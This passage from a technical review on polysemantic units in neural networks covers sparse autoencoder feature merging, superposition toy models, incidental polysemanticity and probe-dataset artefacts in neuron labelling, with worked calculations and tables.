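The joint features that Mencattini and colleagues describe have a different cause, which is the limit on how many features a sparse autoencoder can use at a time. Under this limit, one feature that covers two concepts can replace two separate features. In their model, each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction in activation space, perpendicular to all the others. The activations on an input are the sum of the directions of the concepts it contains.

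They measure polysemanticity by comparing each learned feature with these directions:

P = average over features of (1 − largest squared cosine with any concept direction)

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0. A feature halfway between two concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so it contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten concepts contributes 0.9.

The paper relates P to two other quantities: the rate, which is the average number of active features, and the distortion, which is the mean squared error. Its first theorem states that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate at a given error, or the best error at a given rate. That is true of any extra restriction, because it leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. The more informative result concerns the size of the cost. If every feature stands for one concept and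 is active only when that concept is present, then:

rate + distortion = average number of concepts per input

Each concept in an input either uses one active feature or adds one unit of error. But a merged feature avoids this by reconstructing two concepts while counting as only one active feature. In experiments with 20 artificial concepts, forcing the features to be less polysemantic raised the error, the number of active features or both, as the theory predicts.

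A case with one learned feature and two concepts, A and B, shows when merging helps. Suppose the feature can include a concept's direction only with a coefficient of one, or leave it out. The squared error is then the number of concepts that the reconstruction omits or wrongly adds:

| Input contains | Error with a feature for A | Error with a merged feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only A | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 1 |
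| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The merged feature has a lower error than a feature for A if inputs with both concepts outnumber inputs with only A. The same is true for B, so merging gives the lowest error when the concepts appear together more often than either appears alone. In the cow dataset, the average error is 0.48 with a cow feature, 0.50 with a grass feature and 0.02 with a merged one.

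In their appendix, Mencattini and colleagues consider an autoencoder with two features for three concepts, A, B and C. Suppose the best autoencoder without merged features represents B and C and leaves out A. If both features can be active at once, replacing the feature for B with a merged feature for A and B lowers the error when more than half of the inputs that contain B also contain A. A limit on active features can have a similar effect even when there are enough features for every concept. If only one feature can be active at a time, separate features for cow and grass leave an error on all 480 photographs of cows on grass. A merged feature for cow and grass, together with a feature for cows without grass, leaves no error.

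The merged feature in these examples may have a single meaning, like the compound unit for a cow on grass. The errors in the table are the same whether the feature is active when either concept is present or only when both are. In the appendix, it is active only when both are present, but its P score is still 0.5 because P compares directions, not the inputs that activate the feature.

The true concept directions in real networks are unknown, so nobody can compute P for them. Mencattini and colleagues therefore tested nine substitute measures on published sparse autoencoders, but none clearly changed with rate and error as the trade-off predicts. This result is hard to interpret because the theorem constrains only the best possible autoencoders, and trained ones may fall short of that.

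### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that trained sparse autoencoders can merge concepts. They call this hedging because a feature that should represent one concept also includes part of another to reduce the expected error. In their simplest experiments, they gave a single-feature autoencoder inputs built from two perpendicular directions, one for each concept, and varied how the second concept depended on the first.

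A short calculation predicts what they should find. Suppose the learned feature is active whenever concept 1 is present. The autoencoder also adds a constant, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. Ordinary linear regression then gives the share of concept 2 in the feature that minimises the squared error:

share of concept 2 = P(2 when 1 is present) − P(2 when 1 is absent)

The sign of this difference matches the outcome in all four of their experiments:

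| Relation between the concepts | P(2) with 1 | P(2) without 1 | Difference | What the trained feature contained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Concept 1 only |
| 2 occurs only with 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2, if the sparsity penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 |

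In the independent case, concept 2 appeared in the decoder bias with a size of 0.2, the same value the regression gives. A higher sparsity penalty prevented hedging only when the correlation was weak and positive. In that case, including concept 2 makes the feature active on more inputs, which the penalty discourages. When concept 2 occurs only with concept 1, the feature is already active on those inputs, so including concept 2 does not make it active on any more.

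These results seem to contradict Mencattini and colleagues, who argue that co-occurrence, not correlation, drives merging. The decoder bias explains much of the disagreement, because they set all biases to zero. Without a bias, the best share of concept 2 is P(2 when 1 is present), which can be large even for unrelated concepts. If two independent concepts are each present in 80 per cent of inputs, they appear together in 64 per cent and each appears alone in only 16 per cent, so merging them is worthwhile. A bias can account for the concepts being common, leaving only their correlation for a merged feature to capture. Sparse autoencoders normally have a decoder bias, so correlation is probably the better guide to merging in practice.

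When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second feature, so that it had one for each concept, it recovered both concepts perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or error requires different training data rather than a different architecture. The two-feature experiment shows that this holds only if the number of features is fixed.

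Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations, then added 64 new features and continued training. An old feature that had included part of a missing concept should lose that part once a new feature can represent the concept. The researchers measured how much further the old features moved along the new features' directions than along random ones.

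The movement was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", web code that introduces such links. This fits the case where one concept occurs mainly together with a broader one.

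### Support or frequency

The two theories give different results when one of 1,001 photographs shows a camel on grass. For the linear autoencoder with exact reconstruction, that photograph is enough to make separate units best. For the sparse autoencoder with a single feature, it raises the merged feature's average error from 0.020 to 0.021, while a cow feature still has an error of 0.48, so merging remains much better. The cow feature would have the lower error only if the dataset had more cows without grass than with it, which would take another 461 photographs of cows on sand.

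The difference comes from how each model treats errors. Exact reconstruction requires every example to be reproduced, however rare, so only the support matters at the extremes. Mean squared error weights each example by how often it occurs, so rare exceptions have little influence. Frequency also starts to matter in Dorrell and colleagues' model once it allows errors, as in their example with a probability of 0.01. Real networks allow errors too, so a combination probably has to be reasonably common in the data, not just present, to matter. Dorrell and colleagues' results with thinned-out corners suggest the same.

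The models also differ in whether mixing depends on a shortage. The linear autoencoder has more units than it needs and mixes concepts only to reduce activity, whereas the sparse autoencoder merges them because it has too few features or is allowed to use too few at once.

Neither model explains ResNet-50's unit for lipstick and boars. Suppose the two never appear in the same photograph and most photographs contain neither. In the linear autoencoder, a unit that adds them then has the same activity penalty as two separate units, and the weight penalty favors separate units. In the sparse autoencoder, merging two concepts that never appear together has no advantage. Superposition remains a possible explanation.

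### From the models to a classifier

Dorrell and colleagues' model penalises activity, an important constraint that is rarely used in training ordinary classifiers. When they removed the constraints on activations and weights from their network for "what" and "where", it had mixed units even with complete data. Training data that cover every combination of concepts therefore don't guarantee separate units in a classifier trained in the usual way.

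The choice of activation function also matters. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks using softplus or tanh. With softplus, whose output is always positive, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of two unrelated tasks, compared with 30 per cent for tanh, whose output can be negative. This agrees with the role of nonnegative activations in the theory, since the bias adds no penalty if activations can be negative. Most image classifiers are closer to the softplus networks in this respect.

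A classifier doesn't have to reconstruct the concepts that determine its labels. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) analysed networks that learn labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. In their model, the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of concept values. If the layer is large enough, the best network recovers these sums, but not necessarily the individual concepts. With two classes, only one sum matters, so a classifier for cows and camels needs to recover only one number, which can combine cow and grass in whatever proportions best predict the label.

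Under stronger assumptions, Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit represents one concept. Activations must be nonnegative, the network must keep its activity low, and the layer must have exactly as many units as concepts. The labels must also depend on all the concepts. In simulations, networks with nonnegative outputs learned such units, though slowly. However, the proof assumes that every combination of concept values can occur within each class, so it doesn't establish how a missing combination would affect a classifier.

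The sparse autoencoder results apply less directly to the classifier, because the merging takes place in the autoencoder. Even if a classifier had separate units for cows and grass, a narrow sparse autoencoder could merge them if its training images nearly always showed the two together. This resembles the test-data version of the argument, with the autoencoder's training images in place of the probe dataset, except that adding features to the autoencoder could also separate the two concepts.

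## Mixed units that arise without co-occurrence

A single unit can also respond to concepts that almost never appear in the same image, such as lipstick and boars. The network may have fewer units than useful concepts, its random starting weights may bias the same unit towards both, or the training data may contain too few examples for it to learn the concepts at all.

### More concepts than dimensions

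The standard account of the shortage comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They built a small network that compresses a list of n concept values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of concept values, h is the compressed layer and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W has one column for each concept, and column Wᵢ is the feature direction along which the layer represents concept i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance Iᵢ:

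loss = sum over examples and concepts of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the basic experiments, each concept value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The values are independent, so no two concepts appear together more often than they would by chance.

The researchers first gave the network five concepts and two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each concept was absent from 80 per cent of examples, it represented four concepts, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Using overlapping directions to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

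### Why rare concepts can share cheaply

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two concepts and one number to store them in. Each concept is present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, and is present with probability p. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h):

| Input contains | h | Recovered | Squared error |
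|---|---:|---|---:|
| Neither | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | Only the first | 0 |
| Only the second | −1 | Only the second | 0 |
| Both | 0 | Neither | 2 |

The average error is 2p². If the network stores only the first concept and always outputs the second as absent, the error is p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. A network that fills in the average for the missing concept has a slightly lower error, and sharing is then better only when p is below one third. If each concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, sharing has an error of 0.000002, compared with 0.001 for dropping one concept.

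The calculation also applies to concepts that aren't independent. The penalty for sharing a unit is twice the frequency of images with both concepts, and the penalty for dropping the rarer concept is that concept's frequency. Sharing therefore has the lower penalty if fewer than half of the images with the rarer concept also contain the other. Lipstick and boars easily meet this condition, but cows and grass in the imaginary dataset don't, because every photograph with grass also has a cow.

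Mixed units that arise without co-occurrence are the reverse of what the co-occurrence argument predicts. A network loses little by sharing a unit between two concepts when images show one without the other. The sparse autoencoders that Mencattini and colleagues analysed instead merge concepts that often appear together.

The ReLU at the output is essential. Without it, the network's loss is roughly:

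loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more concepts, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear network, once there are as many represented concepts as dimensions, the benefit of adding another never outweighs the overlap. A ReLU removes the error that one active concept causes in another when their directions have a negative dot product, and a negative constant b can remove small positive errors. Most of the remaining error comes from examples with two or more active concepts, which quickly become scarce as concepts get rarer.

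*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a simpler model with a quadratic loss and found a similar dependence on rarity. As Shi and colleagues explain, independent concepts share dimensions in that model only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme values, exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. The kurtosis of a concept that is either present or absent exceeds 3 when the concept appears in fewer than about 21 per cent of examples.

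### From shared dimensions to mixed units

The compressed layer in the basic model can hold negative numbers, whereas a unit in ResNet-50 can't output them. A unit there can't represent lipstick as a positive activation and boars as a negative one. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the compressed layer too, using ten concepts and five units. For each setting they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

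| How often each concept is present | What the five units represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One concept each |
| 20–50% | Three units have one concept each, and two share three concepts |
| 15% | Two units have one concept each, and three share five |
| 12% | One unit has one concept, and four share six |
| 5–8% | All five units are mixed and carry eight concepts |
| 4% or less | Each concept has a pair of units |

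Five units form exactly ten pairs. If every concept has a different pair, each unit belongs to four pairs and responds to four concepts.

With such a code, one unit could respond to both lipstick and boars, and the layers above could still distinguish them. Suppose lipstick activates units 1 and 2, and boars activate units 1 and 3. Unit 1 is mixed, but units 2 and 3 show which concept is present. The code fails when an image contains both concepts, because units 2 and 3 are then both active, which falsely indicates any third concept assigned to that pair. This failure would be rare because lipstick and boars almost never appear in the same image.

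The example is consistent with ResNet-50's unit, but that is only weak evidence about what caused the unit. Elhage and colleagues also point out that this version of their model doesn't really need the ReLU on its hidden units and bypasses its effect whenever possible. They say it is unclear how much of the detailed structure carries over to real networks.

### Whether more units or more data would help

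More data of the same kind would not remove superposition. The toy networks had unlimited training examples, and superposition was still the best solution.

Changing how often concepts appear mainly changes which ones share units. In one experiment, five equally rare concepts formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When the researchers made one concept about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposed pairs. Separating lipstick from boars through the data would require adding images that contain both, the opposite of the remedy for cows and grass. Even then, a network short of units would probably pair each of them with something else.

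A wider layer addresses the shortage directly. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, holding the number of nonzero weights fixed so that any gain had to come from the extra units. Their network had to report whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully switched on. They trained it with eight units, split each unit in two, divided the incoming weights between the halves, and continued training. Accuracy was 78.7 per cent without splitting, 88.7 per cent with a random split, and 99.4 per cent when the split kept each group's inputs together. In these logical tasks, the concepts' weights also overlapped less after the split.

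The same treatment raised the accuracy of several image classifiers. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in those networks, so the gain is only indirect evidence that their units became less mixed. Narrow layers seem to cause problems in vision networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Hollard and colleagues on convolutional networks with fewer than 1.5 million weights, where bottleneck designs increased the overlap between concepts and limited accuracy.

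### What correlation does when dimensions are scarce

Real concepts aren't independent, so Elhage and colleagues tested whether correlations determine which ones a network represents together. They trained networks on pairs of concepts that were always present or absent together, and on pairs that never appeared together. The never-together concepts pointed in opposite directions, as in the two-concept example. The networks placed always-together concepts at right angles when there was room. When three such pairs had to fit in two dimensions, the concepts in each pair lay side by side.

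If the correlated concepts were also common, the network stopped distinguishing them, keeping one direction for their sum and discarding the difference. All three pairs merged when present in roughly 25 to 50 per cent of examples, and none merged below about 5 per cent.

The cow dataset shows why merging can be worthwhile. Suppose the network has one dimension for both cow and grass:

| What the network stores | Average squared error |
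|---|---:|
| Cow and grass in opposite directions | 0.96 |
| Cow only, with grass always reported absent | 0.48 |
| Cow and grass merged | 0.01 |

The merged version makes mistakes only on the 20 cows on sand, where it outputs half a cow and half a patch of grass. This is the mixture from the co-occurrence argument, but here it also depends on the shortage of dimensions, since the network could recover both concepts exactly with a second one. In a comment on the original paper that Shi and colleagues describe, Tom McGrath found that even two independent concepts can merge if both are common and important and the network has no constants b.

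Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, went on to study correlations in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, and trained the same kind of network to compress and recover these lists. The value it recovers for word i is:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference from other words. If two words tend to appear together, giving them similar directions makes this interference useful, because each word becomes evidence for the other. For example, "December" helps the network recover "Christmas". Earlier work treated interference as noise to keep small or filter out.

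The clearest case involved "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network recovered these words very poorly when each appeared alone in the input, but its outputs explained more than half of their variance in ordinary passages. In 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the recovery of that word. The ReLU and a negative constant kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for similar passages that didn't contain it.

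Aligned directions also need smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about unit length for each concept, so the total squared weight grows with the number of concepts. A network that relies on correlations can work with a total close to the number of dimensions. Weight decay and narrow layers therefore favour alignment. Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when they added weight decay.

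A unit for "December" and "Christmas" would hardly count as polysemantic, since people can see the connection. Cow and grass are a harder case. Aligned directions would let grass count as evidence for a cow, which helps as long as new images have the same correlations as the training set. A wider layer or a weaker correlation should reduce this overlap. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a general rule for when a network aligns concepts and when it filters out the interference, and their network is much simpler than a classifier.

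### Two concepts on one unit by chance

Mixed units can also form when there are plenty of units. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work that became *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, explains how this happens in a toy network with n concepts and at least as many units, m. Every training example contains exactly one concept. If Wᵢ now lists concept i's weights on the m units, the loss is:

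loss = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

The last term penalises the size of the weights, with a strength set by λ. Leaving interference aside, and apart from a constant factor, each weight that isn't yet zero changes during training at the rate:

change in |Wᵢₖ| = (1 − |Wᵢ|²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

Growth is proportional to a weight's current size, but the penalty is the same for every weight. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero. Eventually each concept has only one unit, usually the one that started with the largest random weight for it.

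Two concepts collide if they start with their largest weights on the same unit. By symmetry, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

expected collisions = n(n − 1) / 2m

In half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the concepts interfere and training removes the weaker one from the unit. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU eliminates the interference and both concepts stay on the unit. The expected number of mixed units is therefore about n²/4m.

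The researchers checked this with 256 concepts and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of mixed units fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 mixed units for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest, which had 16 units for every concept. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 units.

More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because such a mixed unit causes no errors on them. *Spectral Superposition* describes these mixtures as stable results of training that are unnecessary for good performance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that noise in the units' activations can have the same effect as the penalty on weights.

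Images containing both concepts might separate them, since opposite signs would then cancel. The researchers acknowledge that their result probably depends on never showing two concepts at once, but argue that most unrelated pairs rarely appear together in practice. Unlike most image classifiers, their network also allows negative activations, so n²/4m is not a forecast for ResNet-50.

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) identified counterintuitive patterns of interference that two small language models shared. They used these patterns to design interventions that changed the behaviour of larger Llama and Gemma models in predictable ways. If chance alone determined the pairings, different networks should mix different concepts, so chance can't be the only cause, though it may still matter for individual units. Correlations in the training text could account for some of the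 agreement between models, since Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which concepts share a dimension.

### Too few examples

The 2022 toy networks had unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on small, fixed datasets. The data had 10,000 independent concepts, each present with probability 0.001, so examples contained ten on average. The compressed layer had two dimensions, which made it easy to plot.

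With a small dataset of T examples, the compressed training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the concept directions formed no recognisable pattern. The network had stored each example as if it were a concept. With a large dataset, it instead represented five concepts as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy, and the error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

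A classifier that stored photographs in this way could easily have units that look polysemantic. A unit that detected one photograph of a boar beside a red fence might respond to boars and to red fences. The CoinRun networks trained on only 100 levels, which seemed to memorise them, may have had a similar problem.

There is too little data here. In a dataset of 1,000 such examples, each concept appears about once, alongside roughly ten others, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from them. Because these co-occurrences are accidental, more examples from the same source will show each concept alongside different ones, so there is no need to search for particular combinations or rebalance the data.

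Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who commented on the paper, tried to find out how many examples are enough. Networks began to learn a concept once it appeared about ten times, and changing the weight decay didn't move that threshold. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn's replication needed about 20,000 examples where the original needed 5,000, and neither side could explain the difference.

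ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so if about ten appearances were enough for photographs, it would have more than enough of lipstick and boars, though it might still have too few of rarer details. Even with a large dataset, a network can also memorize repeated images instead of learning concepts. When Jermyn included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five concepts it would normally have learned. Widening a layer doesn't make up for too little data, since some of the larger networks did worse on new examples than smaller ones.

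### How much each cause contributes

Toy models show that each of these causes can produce mixing, but not how often each does so in a trained classifier. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues concluded that nobody had measured how much superposition, noise during training and misaligned directions each contribute to the polysemantic units of a trained model. The word-form result from *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* doesn't provide this measurement, because it doesn't explain why the other units are mixed.

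The causes are hard to tell apart by measurement because they have similar effects. A list of what each unit responds to doesn't show how many concepts the layer represents or whether their directions overlap. To show that a layer is in superposition because it has too few dimensions, researchers would have to recover more concepts from it than it has dimensions. Finding spare dimensions wouldn't prove that the units became mixed by chance.

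ResNet-50 has a unit that responds to both lipstick and boars. Either a shortage of units or an accidental collision could explain it. A wider layer makes both less likely, so even if the unit disappeared after retraining with one, its cause would remain uncertain.

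## Units that only appear to respond to several concepts

Before looking for the cause of a mixed unit, researchers have to check that the unit is mixed. The images or annotations they used to interpret it may make it look mixed when it isn't. For example, a cow unit looks like a unit for cows and grass if every cow in the probe dataset stands on grass. The opposite error is also possible. If the probe dataset contained no lipstick, ResNet-50's unit for lipstick and boars would look like a unit for boars alone.

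### A concept that nobody recorded

Dorrell and colleagues built a case in which they knew what every unit represented. They trained a linear recurrent network to keep track of three objects while a simulated animal moved around a room of 3 × 3 squares. At the start, the network received each object's position relative to the animal. After that, it received only the animal's moves and had to report where all three objects now were. The objects were in random places in 80 per cent of the rooms, and in the rest they formed a diagonal line, with each object one step north-east of the next.

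The objects' positions were correlated, but every combination could occur. As the theory predicts, each unit responded to just one object. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if they knew about only two of the three objects, the units for the third seemed to respond to both of the others.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a unit is active only when the third object is on the animal's own square, and the diagonal lines can start anywhere:

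P(active, if the second object is one step north-east of the animal) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/9 ≈ 0.29

P(active, if the second object is anywhere else) = 0.8 × 1/9 ≈ 0.09

A unit can be about three times as likely to be active when an object is present as when it is absent, even though the object has no effect on the unit. If this is true of two objects, an analyst who recorded only those two would conclude that the unit responds to both.

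Once the analyst knows where the third object is, the other two add no information about the unit's activity. Dorrell and colleagues' measure of mixing corrects for this, but only for recorded objects. More rooms of the same kind wouldn't help, because the correlation would remain.

Image collections have similar gaps in their annotations. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails looked mixed because nobody had annotated the rails. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that some neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, were also reported as mixed only because relevant variables weren't recorded. They think many of the neurons reported as mixed really are.

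### One unit, two image collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18. They used two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. With both collections, 123 units had an overlap (IoU) of more than 0.04 with some concept, the usual minimum for a label. According to their appendix, 69 of those units received very different labels from the two collections, though the main text gives the number as 60. Two examples:

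| Unit | Concept | Overlap on ADE20K | Overlap on Pascal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| 239 | Horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 257 | Bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |

Only 7 of the 69 units had an overlap above 0.04 with both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that these units are polysemantic and that each collection reveals one of their concepts.

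That test is too strict, because a unit can't overlap much with a concept that hardly appears in the collection. With the cut-off Mu and Andreas used, a unit counts as active at 0.5 per cent of all positions. If a concept occupies fewer than one position in 5,000, even a unit active at all of them has an overlap below 0.04. How often a concept appears also depends on the collection. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K's.

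The datasets also name some concepts differently. ADE20K uses the label "autobus" where Pascal uses "bus", which is probably why all nine units in the comparison that were labelled "bus" using Pascal had exactly zero overlap with "bus" on ADE20K. The study shows that labels depend heavily on the probe dataset, but it does not establish how many of the 69 units are polysemantic.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe a way to measure how well a probe dataset suits a network. They retrained the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce its original predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions 75.7 per cent of the time on ADE20K and 63.7 per cent on Pascal, so ADE20K is probably closer to the training data. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the training images. This is sensible for finding out what a unit does in normal use, but the probe images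 will then have the same gaps as the training data. If every training photograph of a cow contains grass, a similar probe dataset can't show whether a unit that responds to these photographs would respond to a cow without grass.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) had described a similar problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. One of its units could seem to represent a single, simple concept when it actually represented something far more complex. The paper attributes this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text datasets. A researcher who relies on one such dataset could therefore mistake a complex unit for a simple one.

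The same illusion occurred with weighted combinations of units, so examining a combination instead of a single unit doesn't avoid the problem.

### One word with two meanings

In language models, the unrecorded concept can be the word itself. A unit that is active for "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may be responding to the word, even though it seems to mix finance with geography. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tests this with four kinds of sentence pair, which share a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models tested, two sentences with the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of units than two sentences with different words for the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs sharing only the word and 0.076 for pairs sharing only the meaning.

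Sparse autoencoders didn't remove the effect. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on these words did not distinguish their senses. In GPT-2, the share was about the same with 128,000 features as with 32,000, so a shortage of features probably wasn't the main cause.

It is harder to say how many supposedly polysemantic units this explains. Correcting for units that detect word forms removed the flag from 6.5 per cent of the flagged units in one layer of GPT-2, and from 10.4 per cent on average across layers. The researchers consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. The explanation also doesn't fit one of their own examples well, a feature that failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", which have no common word form.

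### Testing a label on new images

A label that comes from one dataset should also work on images from elsewhere. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, built this test into a method called concept induction. They applied it to a ResNet50V2 that recognises ten kinds of scene, and labelled the 64 units in its last hidden layer as follows:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network. For each unit, collect the images with at least 80 per cent of its highest activation (the positive set) and those with at most 20 per cent (the negative set).
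2. Match the objects annotated in each image to a hierarchy of about two million concepts taken from Wikipedia.
3. Have a logic program find the concept, or combination of concepts, that best separates the two sets. Its score is called coverage:

   coverage = (positive images with the concept + negative images without it) ÷ all images in both sets

4. Search Google Images for the label and run most of the results through the network.
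5. Confirm the label if at least 80 per cent of these new images activate the unit.

For unit 1, the program chose the label "cross walk". The researchers found 233 images by searching for that label and used 186 of them for confirmation. The unit was active on 165 of the 186, or 88.7 per cent, so they confirmed the label. It was also active on 28.9 per cent of the images found by searching for other units' labels.

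Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 units. Two units shared the label "skyscraper", so later work gives the result as 19, the number of distinct labels. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and another scene collection, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units. On a separate set of images, 29 of these units also responded significantly more strongly to images that matched their label. Six of the 32 had the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise.

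### What a confirmed label leaves out

Confirmation depends only on images that match a unit's label, so it can't reveal a second concept. The ResNet-50 unit that responds to both lipstick and boars would probably pass the test with the label "lipstick", since pictures of lipstick activate it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows the same weakness with a test that removes some of a concept's labels, which should lower a good measure of fit. Concept induction bases confirmation on the share of labelled inputs that activate the unit. Across six settings, this share fell in only 38 to 49 per cent of cases, which is no better than chance. The correlation between labels and activations fell in at least 99 per cent of cases in both layers of a scene classifier.

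A label with two concepts can also make a unit look polysemantic when it responds to only one. One unit in Sen Sarma and colleagues' study has the confirmed label "pillow, ceiling fan", but the method searches for both terms together. The new images are likely to show bedrooms with both objects, so they don't reveal whether the unit responds to pillows, ceiling fans or bedrooms. Separate searches for each object would be more informative.

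The images that don't match the label provide some of the missing information. One of the "snowy mountain" units, unit 0, was active on 95 per cent of the images found with its own label and 52.57 per cent of the others. Suppose someone runs 1,000 new images through the network, and one in ten shows a snowy mountain:

| | Images | Images that activate the unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Snowy mountain | 100 | 95 |
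| Anything else | 900 | 473 |

Only 95 of the unit's 568 activations, about 17 per cent, are for snowy mountains. The base rate is 10 per cent, so an activation is only weak evidence of a snowy mountain.

However, this doesn't mean the unit has several strong meanings. Any activation above zero appears to count here, and most of the activations on other images are weak. In the separate set of test images, the median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else. Some of the other images may also contain an unlabelled snowy mountain or something related to one. Dalal and colleagues noticed bushes and other parts of roads among the images that activated the crosswalk unit without matching its label. "Bushes" was also one of the program's next choices for that unit's label.

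### Error margins

A higher threshold removes many of the weak activations. In Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, the authors measured how often images without the labelled concept still pass each threshold:

| Unit and label | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, building | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
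| 43, central reservation | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| 62, buffet | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

They call these percentages error margins and interpret them as the chance that a detection is wrong. For example, they conclude that when unit 62 exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum, "buffet" is wrong at most about 12.4 per cent of the time. This overlooks how rare buffets are. If one image in ten shows a buffet, the label is wrong at least 57 per cent of the time, even if every buffet image that activates the unit at all also passes the higher threshold. The table also doesn't show how many correct images each higher threshold excludes, so readers can't use it to choose the best one.

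The margins also depend on the images. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 ADE20K images, after paying people to add missing annotations. The margins were lower for many concepts, but 25.8 per cent of the images without a buffet passed the 20 per cent threshold for buffets, about twice the share in the Google images.

Several units together identified skyscrapers more reliably than one unit alone. Unit 22 showed some activation on 99.4 per cent of skyscraper images and 54.9 per cent of other images. All four skyscraper units were active together on 80.6 per cent of skyscraper images and 13.1 per cent of the others. If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, requiring all four units to be active raises the chance that "skyscraper" is correct from 17 to 41 per cent. A single unit's responses to other images are therefore less of a problem when the next layer can combine it with other units.

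### An index of polysemanticity

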